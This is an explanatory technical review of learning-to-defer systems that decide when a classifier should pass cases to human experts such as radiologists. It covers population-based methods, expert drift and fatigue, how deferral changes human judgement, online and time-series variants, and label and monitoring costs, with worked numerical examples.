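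The L2D-Pop loss doesn't strictly require every expert to label every image. It sums over whichever experts labeled each image, so the number of experts can vary and two images need not have any in common. A hospital could therefore train L2D-Pop on an incomplete archive like the NIH X-rays, but Tailor and colleagues didn't test how much accuracy falls when the archive has many gaps.

Ramgolam and colleagues instead generate the missing expert predictions. They extend Hemmer and colleagues' method from one expert to a population by training a single model to predict whether each expert will be correct. The model receives an image and an expert's context set, and uses attention to find the expert's most relevant past answers. As in the earlier method, the model uses FixMatch to train on images the expert hasn't answered. It then generates an artificial prediction for each expert on every image,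 and L2D-Pop trains on these predictions.

If several experts fail on blurred images, one shared model, unlike ten separate ones, can learn this pattern from all of them and then recognise it in an expert who has labelled only two blurred images.

### Ten synthetic experts with a hundred labels each

Ramgolam and colleagues simulated ten experts. Each was always right on eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on 34 of the 43 classes of traffic signs. The researchers tested the system with five experts from the training population and five new ones, giving it a context set of 50 answers for each expert. The table shows system accuracy.

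| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per training expert | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Classifier alone | 76.3% | 90.4% | 74.8% |
| Expert alone | 82.0% | 82.0% | 86.9% |
| Deferral, average expert only | 85.8% | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Deferral, fine-tuned to the expert | 85.8% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| L2D-Pop encoder | 89.1% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| L2D-Pop encoder with attention | 88.8% | 93.1% | 92.9% |

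The systems also came close to matching versions trained on complete real predictions. Ramgolam and colleagues report that only 50 labels per expert closed most of the gap.

Most of the improvement over the classifier doesn't depend on recognising the expert. On CIFAR-10, the system for the average expert gains 9.5 points, and the context set adds at most another 3.3. On traffic signs, the figures are 15.4 and 2.7. A hospital that can't collect a context set from every new radiologist would still get most of the benefit, provided its radiologists are as similar to one another as these experts are.

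The experts in this test are very alike. If each expert knows eight of ten classes, only 45 different experts are possible, and any two share at least six classes. A new expert is therefore always similar to one the system has seen. Ramgolam and colleagues state that the results hold for both familiar and new experts, but their figures pool the two groups. An average of 89.1% could also come from 92.4% with familiar experts and 85.8% with new ones, in which case the context set would not have helped with new experts.

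Ramgolam and colleagues deliberately used a weak classifier with only two convolutional blocks. They explain that a large network would be nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 and leave little reason to defer. But their method already trains a large network on the ground truth to compute the embeddings. A hospital would use that network as its classifier too, so the gain from deferral would be much smaller than 12 points.

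### Weak experts and inconsistent answers

Ramgolam and colleagues also varied how many CIFAR-10 classes each expert knew. The table gives the change in system accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the classifier alone.

| Classes known | Average expert only | Fine-tuned | Encoder | Encoder with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −11.8 | −12.3 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| 5 | −3.8 | −4.1 | +4.4 | +4.9 |
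| 8 | +9.3 | +9.4 | +12.9 | +12.7 |

When experts know only two classes, every system does worse than one that never defers, and attention widens the encoder's shortfall to 3.6 points. L2D-Pop with attention beats the system for the average expert by 8.2 points here, but still does worse than never deferring. Tailor and colleagues mainly compared L2D-Pop with an average-expert system, and their most diverse experts knew only one CIFAR-10 class, so L2D-Pop's lead in those tests doesn't show that deferral was worthwhile.

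A hospital can compare the finished system with the classifier alone on held-out X-rays for which it has the radiologist's real answers, and switch deferral off if the classifier does better.

Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent answers among the first few labels can do disproportionate damage. On traffic signs, 86 labels amount to two per class, so one mistake makes an expert who is reliable on a class appear to get half of it wrong. The model may then repeat the mistake across hundreds of artificial predictions. Ramgolam and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the method of Nguyen and colleagues copes better with noisy answers but needs more labels.

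A hospital can't ensure that a radiologist reads X-rays consistently. A radiologist who reads 90% of a certain kind of X-ray correctly, with no pattern to the errors, has about a 65% chance of making at least one error in ten readings. Having the radiologist read the same X-rays twice would show how often their answers differ, but would double the cost of the labels.

### A profile of skill for each class

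The encoder in L2D-Pop has to learn from examples how to summarise an expert. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) replaces this encoder with a calculation that needs no training. It estimates the expert's accuracy on each class from the context set with a Beta-Binomial model, a standard way of combining a prior belief about a probability with a count of successes.

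Suppose the hospital expects a new radiologist to be right on 80% of X-rays that show an opacity, and gives this expectation the same weight as ten readings, eight right and two wrong. If the newcomer then reads six such X-rays and gets s of them right, the estimate is

$$\frac{8+s}{10+6}$$

which is 87.5% if all six are right and 68.8% if three are. With no readings it stays at 80%, so the system has a sensible starting point for a newcomer without a context set. The model also keeps track of uncertainty, which shrinks as the readings accumulate.

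A profile of this kind can also be used to estimate how likely the radiologist is to be right about a single image. Suppose the classifier gives "opacity" a probability of 0.6, and the radiologist's estimated accuracy is 90% on X-rays with an opacity and 70% on the others. If the radiologist's errors depend only on the class, the probability that the radiologist is right is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82%. The classifier has only a 60% chance of being right, so the system should defer to the radiologist.

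Because of the profile, experts don't need to annotate the training images. The hospital knows each image's true label, so it can look up the expert's estimated accuracy for that label in the profile. The loss can use this estimate instead of the expert's answer to that image, which standard training would need. The expert labels only the context set, which contained between 60 and 165 images in the experiments. For a dataset of blood cells, each expert labelled 120 images, while the training set had 11,959. At 30 seconds an image, labelling the context set would take an expert one hour, while labelling the training set would take almost 100.

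A profile that counts an expert's answers by class describes the expert more coarsely than an encoder with attention can. If a radiologist's accuracy depends on whether the X-ray shows a support device, the encoder could in principle capture this, but the profile can't, however large the context set is.

### Experts unlike those in training

In 2026, the same researchers published a revised method in *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*. They argue that systems like L2D-Pop fail on newcomers whose skills differ from the training experts', because the encoder receives information about each class in a fixed position. If every training expert who was good at skin lesions happened to be good at melanoma, the network can learn to defer whenever there are signs of melanoma. It would then not have learned to defer to a newcomer who is good at a different lesion.

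The revised system gives the rejector information such as the classifier's confidence in its first choice and the expert's estimated accuracy on that class, without identifying the class. If the classifier's first choice is melanoma with a confidence of 0.55, and the expert's estimated accuracy on melanoma is 0.85, the rejector receives 0.55 and 0.85. It would receive the same two numbers, and make the same decision, if the first choice were a harmless mole with the same confidence and estimated accuracy. The researchers prove that renumbering the classes leaves the decisions unchanged, which isn't true of standard encoders in general.

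This helps if the relation between confidence and skill is the same for every class. If the classifier is overconfident only about melanoma, a rejector that never learns which class is melanoma can't correct for it. Calibrating the classifier separately for each class beforehand would reduce the problem.

The researchers report that their system needs fewer annotations than earlier methods and gets better results with unseen experts, including experts outside the range of the training population. They tested it on medical images and on ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs labelled by real people. Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on ImageNet-16H ID*, a third-party list of benchmark results, gives the following system accuracies for experts from the training population.

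| Level of distortion | Standard system for several experts | L2D-Pop, better of two versions | Identity-Free Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 66% | 75% | 76% |
| 110 | 62% | 69% | 72% |
| 125 | 54% | 62% | 64% |

With familiar experts, most of the improvement over the standard system comes from describing each expert with a context set, which L2D-Pop also does. The new design adds one to three points. Its advantage should be larger with unfamiliar experts, which it was built for, but these figures don't cover them.

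### Labels before training and labels per newcomer

| Method | Expert predictions before training | Per new expert |
|---|---|---|
| L2D-Pop as tested on CIFAR-10 | 10 × 45,000 = 450,000 | 50 |
| Ramgolam and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 50 |
| Ramgolam and colleagues, traffic signs | 10 × 86 = 860 | 50 |
| *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* | 60–165 per training expert | 60–165 |

On CIFAR-10, Ramgolam and colleagues' total is 1,250 predictions, including a context set from each of the five new experts. At 30 seconds per prediction, that takes a little over ten hours. The total rises to 1,500 if the five familiar experts also label fresh context sets. Either total is about 0.3% of the predictions needed to annotate the full training set.

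Ten training experts with 120 labels each would give *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* a similar total of 1,200 labels. The method generates no artificial predictions, so one mistake by an expert changes one count in a profile instead of producing many wrong pseudo-labels.

Compared with the single-expert method, learning from many experts saves a new expert less time than the idea suggests. Hemmer and colleagues needed 120 answers for a task with 20 classes, which takes an hour. Labeling a context set of 50 takes 25 minutes, the 140 images that L2D-Pop used for skin lesions take 70 minutes, and 165 take more than 80 minutes. The main benefit for a hospital is that it doesn't have to retrain the system. A locum radiologist could read some archived X-rays as a warm-up, as Tailor and colleagues suggest, and the system would be ready at the start of the shift.

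Another method does without a trained deferral rule. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The set shows which labels remain in doubt, and the system can use it to choose an expert. The hospital doesn't have to retrain anything when the team changes, but it still needs some answers from each newcomer to know what that person is good at.

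### How much real experts differ

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated experts. Alves and colleagues attribute the widespread use of simulation to a lack of large public datasets with several real experts, and Strong and colleagues give the same reason for simulating experts in their own work.

Real experts can be much harder to recognise from a few answers than synthetic ones. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the 2,571 crowdworkers in CIFAR10H were right on 94.9% of images on average. A context set of 50 answers from a worker with that accuracy contains two to three errors on average, spread over ten classes, and about one set in 14 contains none. A synthetic expert who knows eight of the ten classes makes about nine errors in 50, all on the same two classes.

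Real annotators also tend to make the same mistakes. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* describes the labels in CIFAR10H as correlated and noisy. In its tests, a classifier alone was right on 88.9% of images, and a method that deferred every image reached about 95%. Shared mistakes make a new expert easier to predict from other experts' records, but they also make a context set less useful, because a system for the average expert will already make most of the right decisions.

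Radiologists may vary more than the crowdworkers but less than the synthetic experts, since a chest specialist and a general radiologist can differ more than two people looking at everyday photographs. A hospital can use its archive to check how much its radiologists differ before it builds anything. If ten radiologists have each read 200 similar X-rays and all have a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone makes their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The hospital can compare the actual spread with the spread expected from chance, first overall and then separately for X-rays with and without a support device. If the radiologists don't differ by clearly more than chance on either kind, one deferral rule for the average radiologist is enough, and newcomers don't need a context set.

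## What happens when the expert's behaviour changes

A deferral system learns from a record of how the radiologist read X-rays. Its deferral rule stays right only if the radiologist keeps reading them in much the same way.

Suppose the hospital's system defers 40% of its X-rays. The classifier would be right on 85% of these, and the radiologist was right on 90% when the hospital collected the training data. Deferral then adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 points to overall accuracy. If the radiologist's accuracy on the same X-rays later falls to 75%, deferral lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. The system keeps deferring because its rejector still relies on the old figure.

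### Four kinds of change

Another person may take over from the expert. Tailor and colleagues give the example of a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who fills in during a staff shortage. The hospital at least knows when this happens and can collect a context set for the new radiologist.

The same radiologist's behaviour may also change with experience, fatigue, illness or new criteria. These changes are unannounced and may not show up in overall accuracy. For example, a radiologist who starts to report very faint opacities will miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms, so accuracy rises on X-rays that contain faint opacities and falls on those that don't.

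A radiologist's overall accuracy can change just because the mix of cases does. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of X-rays that show a support device and 70% of those that don't. If the share with a device falls from a half to a fifth, overall accuracy drops from 80% to 74%. A rejector that recognises the device can keep its rule, because accuracy on each kind of X-ray is the same as before. A new scanner is a more serious change, because it may produce images on which nobody has measured the radiologist or the classifier.

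Finally, the radiologist may read an X-ray differently because the system deferred it. This change begins on the first day of use, and training data collected without a deferral system do not reflect it.

### Measured drift in real experts

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, cites several studies of people whose accuracy changed within a day or a week. In one, by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020), 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. This 11-point difference is more than twice the five-point advantage in the hospital example. But specificity alone can't distinguish tiredness from a change in the criteria for flagging a patient, since radiologists who flag more patients may also find more cancers.

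Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) followed radiology residents over the working week. The residents' performance declined during each day and partly recovered after the midday break. The recovery was weaker towards the end of the week.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick also looked for drift among the CIFAR10H crowdworkers. They found nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Some of these nine may not have drifted. If a worker has a constant 85% chance of labelling each image correctly and each half has 100 images, a fall that large happens by chance about 2% of the time, and CIFAR10H has 2,571 workers.

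### How people respond to a deferred case

Researchers usually collect people's and models' answers separately, then calculate how accurate a combined system would be. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes this practice, which assumes that people answer deferred cases the same way as any others.

Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption on conservation data in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). They varied whether participants saw the model's prediction and whether they were told that the system had deferred. Telling people about the deferral while hiding the prediction made them significantly more accurate. A visible prediction can anchor people, pulling their judgement towards the model's answer.

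However, showing people the model's view can sometimes work better than hiding it. In a pilot study in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024), Strong, Men and Noble gave participants guidance from a language model along with the deferred cases. Every participant became more accurate, and the guidance helped people reach the right answer even when the model was wrong. The two experiments used different tasks and showed participants different information, so a hospital would need to test which approach works better for its own radiologists.

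In an experiment with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* found that withholding the model's prediction on some cases partly prevented the harm that inaccurate predictions do to treatment decisions. But when clinicians learned that the model had abstained, they made significantly more false negative errors. They may have taken the missing prediction as a negative result. A hospital that monitors only overall accuracy could overlook this change.

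A deferral system also changes the mix of cases that a person sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of deferral system on chest X-rays, 3.21% of which showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The systems deferred about 10% of all images, but between 38% and 48% of the pneumothorax cases. If pneumothorax was equally rare in the test images, roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred images showed it.

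To test whether the mix affects people, they recruited 300 online participants and kept the 226 who hadn't repeatedly left the browser tab. Each participant classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth, without feedback. A deferral system had passed all of these images on to the expert.

| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 65% |
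| 50% | 72% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% | 66% |

Participants did worst on whichever kind of galaxy they saw most. The figures imply that they answered "smooth" for about 57% of images when 90% were smooth, and for about 40% when only 10% were. They seem to have expected a fairly even mix and adjusted their answers towards it. The mix had no significant effect in a statistical model that accounted for the kind of galaxy, so participants weren't clearly worse at telling the two kinds apart.

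Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who distrust a long run of the same answer in a multiple-choice test. In the two uneven groups, participants who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, when 90% of galaxies are smooth, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so a switch to "not smooth" is likely to be wrong whatever the participant's reason for switching. Pesenti and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

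Studies of airport screening and mammography have found the opposite pattern, in which people miss the rare target. A radiologist who knows how common a disease is and later learns the diagnosis may therefore respond differently from an online participant classifying galaxies.

The result still matters for training on few labels. Hemmer and colleagues drew their small samples with equal numbers from each class, whereas one class may dominate the deferred cases. Suppose an expert is right on 75% of a balanced sample and the classifier on 70% of the same kinds of image. Once the system starts deferring, the mix of classes becomes uneven and the expert's accuracy falls to 65%. The classifier, at 70%, would now be the better choice, but the expert's answers on the balanced sample could not have shown this.

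### Why a small set of answers makes the system more vulnerable

A radiologist needs more than eight weeks to read all 40,000 training images. Those answers come from different times of day and different days of the week, so they average over the radiologist's good and bad hours. A set of 120 answers takes one hour to collect and may reflect only how the radiologist performed during that hour.

Suppose the radiologist is right on 90% of the deferred X-rays when fresh and 75% when tired, and spends half the working time in each state. The average is 82.5%, so a classifier that is right on 85% should handle these X-rays if the system can't distinguish the two states. But if the hospital collects all 120 answers at eight in the morning, the radiologist appears to be right on 90%, and the system defers. Spreading the same readings over ten working days, at 12 a day, would avoid much of this error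 without using more of the radiologist's time.

The 120 answers are too few to estimate accuracy separately for each hour, though. With 12 answers for each of ten hours, the standard error is almost nine percentage points at an accuracy of 90%.

Methods that generate artificial expert predictions also make it hard to update a deferral system when the expert's behaviour changes. Hemmer and colleagues' method uses 120 real answers from a radiologist to generate 39,880 artificial ones, all based on the radiologist's behaviour at the time. If the hospital later adds 120 new answers, they make up only 0.3% of the training set, so the hospital has to train a new expertise predictor and replace every artificial prediction.

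The system also has to decide how many of the radiologist's old real answers to keep. If it pools 360 old answers at 90% accuracy with 120 new ones at 75%, the average is 86.25%. That is above the classifier's 85%, so the system would still defer to the radiologist, even though the radiologist is now ten points less accurate.

### How many checked answers it takes to notice

To detect a fall in accuracy, the hospital needs fresh answers for which it knows the truth. Let p₀ be the old accuracy and p₁ the lower one that it wants to detect. A one-sided 5% test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and a power of 80% means that it catches a real fall four times out of five. The usual approximation for the number of answers is

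$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives ((1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)/0.1)² ≈ 69.

| Fall in accuracy | Checked answers | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 75% | 33 | 17 minutes |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 35 minutes |
| 90% to 85% | about 250 | just over 2 hours |

The hospital could raise an alarm if the radiologist makes at least 12 errors in 70 readings. A radiologist who is still right 90% of the time has a 4% chance of triggering the alarm, and one whose accuracy has fallen to 80% has a 77% chance. In the opening example, deferral stops being worthwhile when the radiologist's accuracy drops below 85%. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250 answers, twice as many as the hospital used to train the system.

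If the hospital monitors each type of X-ray separately, it needs a full set of answers for each one. With four types, it would need about 280 answers in total to detect a fall to 80% in any one of them. If the false-alarm rate is 5% for each type, testing all four once gives a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing a single type every month for a year gives a 46% chance, so a hospital that tests often needs a stricter threshold and even more answers.

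Waiting for the true diagnosis leads to more avoidable errors. Suppose later tests confirm the diagnosis for one deferred X-ray in ten. The hospital then has to defer 700 X-rays to obtain 70 checked answers. If the radiologist is right on 80% and the classifier would have been right on 85%, the system makes about 35 more errors in the meantime than if it had used the classifier.

Mixing archived X-rays with known diagnoses into the radiologist's normal work would give checked answers sooner. The radiologist would also read these X-rays under ordinary working conditions rather than in a separate test session. But *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* warns that an employer could use the growing record of errors to monitor individual workers, and recommends using the record only for deferral decisions.

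The hospital may also want to know whether deferral still helps, whatever the radiologist's accuracy used to be. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) treat this as a causal question in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*. If the hospital has stored the classifier's answers on deferred X-rays, it can compare them with the radiologist's. If it has only the radiologist's answers on those X-rays, it can compare accuracy just above and just below the deferral threshold. X-rays on either side should be similar except for who answered them, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold estimates the effect of deferral there. Palomba and colleagues point out that this estimate doesn't describe X-rays far from the threshold.

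This comparison includes any change caused by the deferral itself, because the radiologist's answers come from real deferred cases. But it needs many such cases, because with 200 X-rays on each side and accuracies of 90% and 85%, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 3.3 points.

### Repeating the labelling

The simplest remedy is to collect new answers from the expert at regular intervals. Collecting 120 answers a month takes the radiologist 12 hours a year, compared with 333 hours for one complete annotation. Monthly samples can reveal slow changes, such as growing experience, but not changes within a day, such as tiredness every afternoon.

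Refreshing a context set takes less time and requires no retraining. A hospital could also keep a rolling set of the 50 most recent checked answers. A shorter history reflects a change sooner because it contains less old behaviour, but it gives a noisier estimate of accuracy. With 50 answers and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about four percentage points. If accuracy drops from 90% to 75% halfway through those 50 answers, the estimate would be about 82.5%.

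Tailor and colleagues cite a radiologist's mental decline as a reason for deferral systems to adapt, but their method assumes that experts come from a fixed population. A declining radiologist may soon resemble none of the experts used in training, and the experiments included no expert whose behaviour changed during use.

### Using the time of day and recent results

EDA-L2D, the method in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, lets the deferral rule depend on time. It aims for the usual optimal rule, using the expert's current chance of being right. The classifier stays the same because the method assumes only the expert changes.

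One version learns a separate deferral score for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its input for each case is the image's features and whether the expert was right on the last deferred case. The researchers cut the CIFAR-10 training images into sequences of 50 and simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real CIFAR10H annotators. The table shows system accuracy.

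| System | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ignores time | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| Separate score for each step | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing when the expert tends to get worse. Feedback on whether the expert was right on recent cases adds at most 0.36 points. Feedback helps more if the expert departs from the usual pattern, but the gain is still small. It added 0.58 points when the researchers temporarily lowered annotator 454's accuracy by another 15 points. A hospital whose radiologist tires at the same hours every day could therefore get most of the benefit by using only the time of day.

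The researchers also replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' own 200 answers each. The recurrent version beat the standard system by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The test didn't use a new session, because the annotators' accuracy curves, which the system had learned in training, came from the same answers. The replay shows that the method works on images of varying difficulty, but not that an annotator who tired after 30 steps on one day would do so on another.

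For chest X-rays, the researchers simulated a radiologist using the average curves of the residents in the fatigue study. They trained a separate model for each weekday and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a random image with a finding gets a higher score than a random image without it. In the general group, EDA-L2D raised the AUROC from 0.792 to about 0.837. But the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain would probably be smaller with a real radiologist.

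Training EDA-L2D uses the expert's answer to every image, along with its place in the sequence, so the method doesn't reduce the need for expert labels. On CIFAR-10, training used 45,000 simulated answers, or 900 for each time step. A hospital with 120 answers could at most adjust its estimates using a fatigue curve measured on other people.

### Learning online from experts who come and go

Online methods can keep adjusting their rule during use. The algorithm of Dang and colleagues handles a changing pool of experts as well as changes in their skill. Each round proceeds as follows:

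1. A case arrives, together with a list of the experts who are available.
2. The system computes a score for every label and every available expert, using a weighted sum of the case's features.
3. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but with probability γ it picks one of the options at random.
4. It learns only whether the chosen option was right, and updates its weights.

The system gets less feedback than others in this field. If it gives a wrong label itself, it doesn't learn the right one unless there were only two possible labels. It gives extra weight to the results of options it seldom tries, as the method of DeSalvo and colleagues does. Absent experts don't affect that round's scores.

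Under Dang and colleagues' assumptions, the expected regret against the best fixed rule after T cases is at most of the order

$$(BN^{3/2}\rho+1)\,T^{2/3}$$

where N is the number of labels and experts, B limits the size of the weights, and ρ limits the size of the inputs. The regret per case shrinks with the cube root of T, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. If one option is clearly best in almost every case, the rate improves to √T, and halving takes four times as many.

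For two labels and one radiologist, with B = 3 and ρ = √2, the bound falls below T only after about 12,000 cases, ignoring constants. Before that, it is weaker than the trivial limit of one point lost per case.

Measuring regret against a fixed rule is another limitation. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of cases in the first half of the year and 60% in the second, while the classifier is right on 80% throughout. If the inputs don't include the date, the best fixed rule is to use the classifier all year. A system that matched this rule would have no regret, but switching from the radiologist to the classifier at midyear would give the right answer on 85% of cases. Dang and colleagues allow the inputs to include time or other facts about the current state, but someone has to supply the features that reveal the change.

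The random choices would also be hard to accept in a hospital. In the theorem, γ is the smaller of 1/2 and t<sup>−1/3</sup> for case number t, which gives about 700 random choices in the first 10,000 cases. With two labels and one radiologist, a third of those choices would give the patient the wrong label. A hospital could limit the random choices to extra consultations, but the published guarantee doesn't cover that version.

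In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert started with perfect knowledge of two categories and guessed on the others. Their areas of knowledge then shifted gradually throughout the experiment, while their availability varied at random. The system continued to choose experts who were accurate on the articles it gave them, and its own accuracy rose. However, the experts changed far more slowly than a radiologist who tires over a single day. The experiment also used a different rule for the size of each update than the one in the proof.

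In a separate test, Dang and colleagues combined the human annotators of CIFAR10H into three groups and added errors to their labels, which lowered each group's accuracy to about 44%. The system was right on 65.2% of noise-corrupted images, compared with 61.5% for a rule based on the classifier's confidence. The experts' skills stayed fixed, so the test doesn't show how the system performs when people's skills change.

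### Changing conditions in forecasting

A system can learn about an expert it has stopped using by consulting that expert at random, or by inferring the expert's current behaviour from another expert's. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach for numerical forecasts. The system either issues its own forecast or pays for one from an expert.

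It first learns from an archive how the experts' forecasts and the true values move together. The model separates influences that all experts share from those that affect only one, and it can switch between several regimes, such as ordinary and unusual demand. In use, it sees the true value after every round but only the forecast of the expert it consulted. If d<sub>A</sub> is the forecast of the consulted expert A, measured relative to a reference, the system updates its expectation for another expert B by

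$$\mu_B^{\text{new}}=\mu_B+\frac{\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_{AA}}\,(d_A-\mu_A)$$

where the μs are the expected values, σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance between the two experts and σ<sub>AA</sub> is the variance of A. Suppose both variances are 4 and the covariance is 3.2. If A's forecast is 2 units higher than expected, the expectation for B rises by 1.6. The variance for B falls from 4 to 1.44, although nobody asked B anything. When an expert returns after an absence, the system can therefore start from an updated estimate.

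The system always takes the option with the lowest expected cost and never consults an expert at random. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its regret over T rounds still grows no faster than √T, even when measured against an ideal rule that can change its choice every round. This holds if the model of the process is exact and the true value reveals how the experts' costs differ. It also holds if the archive is large enough to rule out inaccurate models in advance and the remaining models are almost exact.

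They compared the system with eight online algorithms on three real time series. Cost is the squared forecasting error plus any consultation fees.

| Series | This system | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Jena | 2.502 | 2.768 |
| Melbourne | 2.321 | 2.360 |

On the Delhi series, where consultations cost money, the system consulted an expert in only eight of 472 rounds. On the Jena series, it consulted in every round when consultation was free, in 60.6% of rounds at a fee of 0.8, and never at a fee of 6.4. In a separate Jena test with withdrawn experts, keeping its estimates of absent experts helped little. The cost was 2.906 when the system kept them and 2.915 when it reset them.

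The experts in these tests were four regression models trained on earlier data. The changing conditions were real, but none of the experts was a person who could tire, learn or react to a deferral. The archive also has to contain every available expert's forecast on every date, so the method reduces the number of consultations in use but not the number of expert labels needed for training.

### Tests on real people

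| Remedy | Evidence on changing experts |
|---|---|
| Periodic relabelling | no direct test in these studies |
| Context sets | mostly new simulated experts |
| EDA-L2D | simulated drift and a replay of 600 real answers |
| Online learning with varying experts | simulated drift |
| Switching model for time series | real changes in the data, with regression models as experts |

None of these tests covers how people respond to being given deferred cases. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that one class may dominate the deferred cases, or designing the deferral method to account for how the mix of classes affects them, but they tested neither idea in their experiment.

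A hospital could reduce the problem by collecting its few labels in two rounds. It could train a first system on the radiologist's readings of 60 X-rays from a balanced sample, then let that system choose the next 60. The radiologist would read these with the usual deferral message. If the radiologist does worse on the second set than the first system predicted, the X-rays may be harder than expected or the deferral may have changed the radiologist's behaviour. To separate these explanations, the hospital could ask the radiologist to read similar X-rays in a balanced set without the message.
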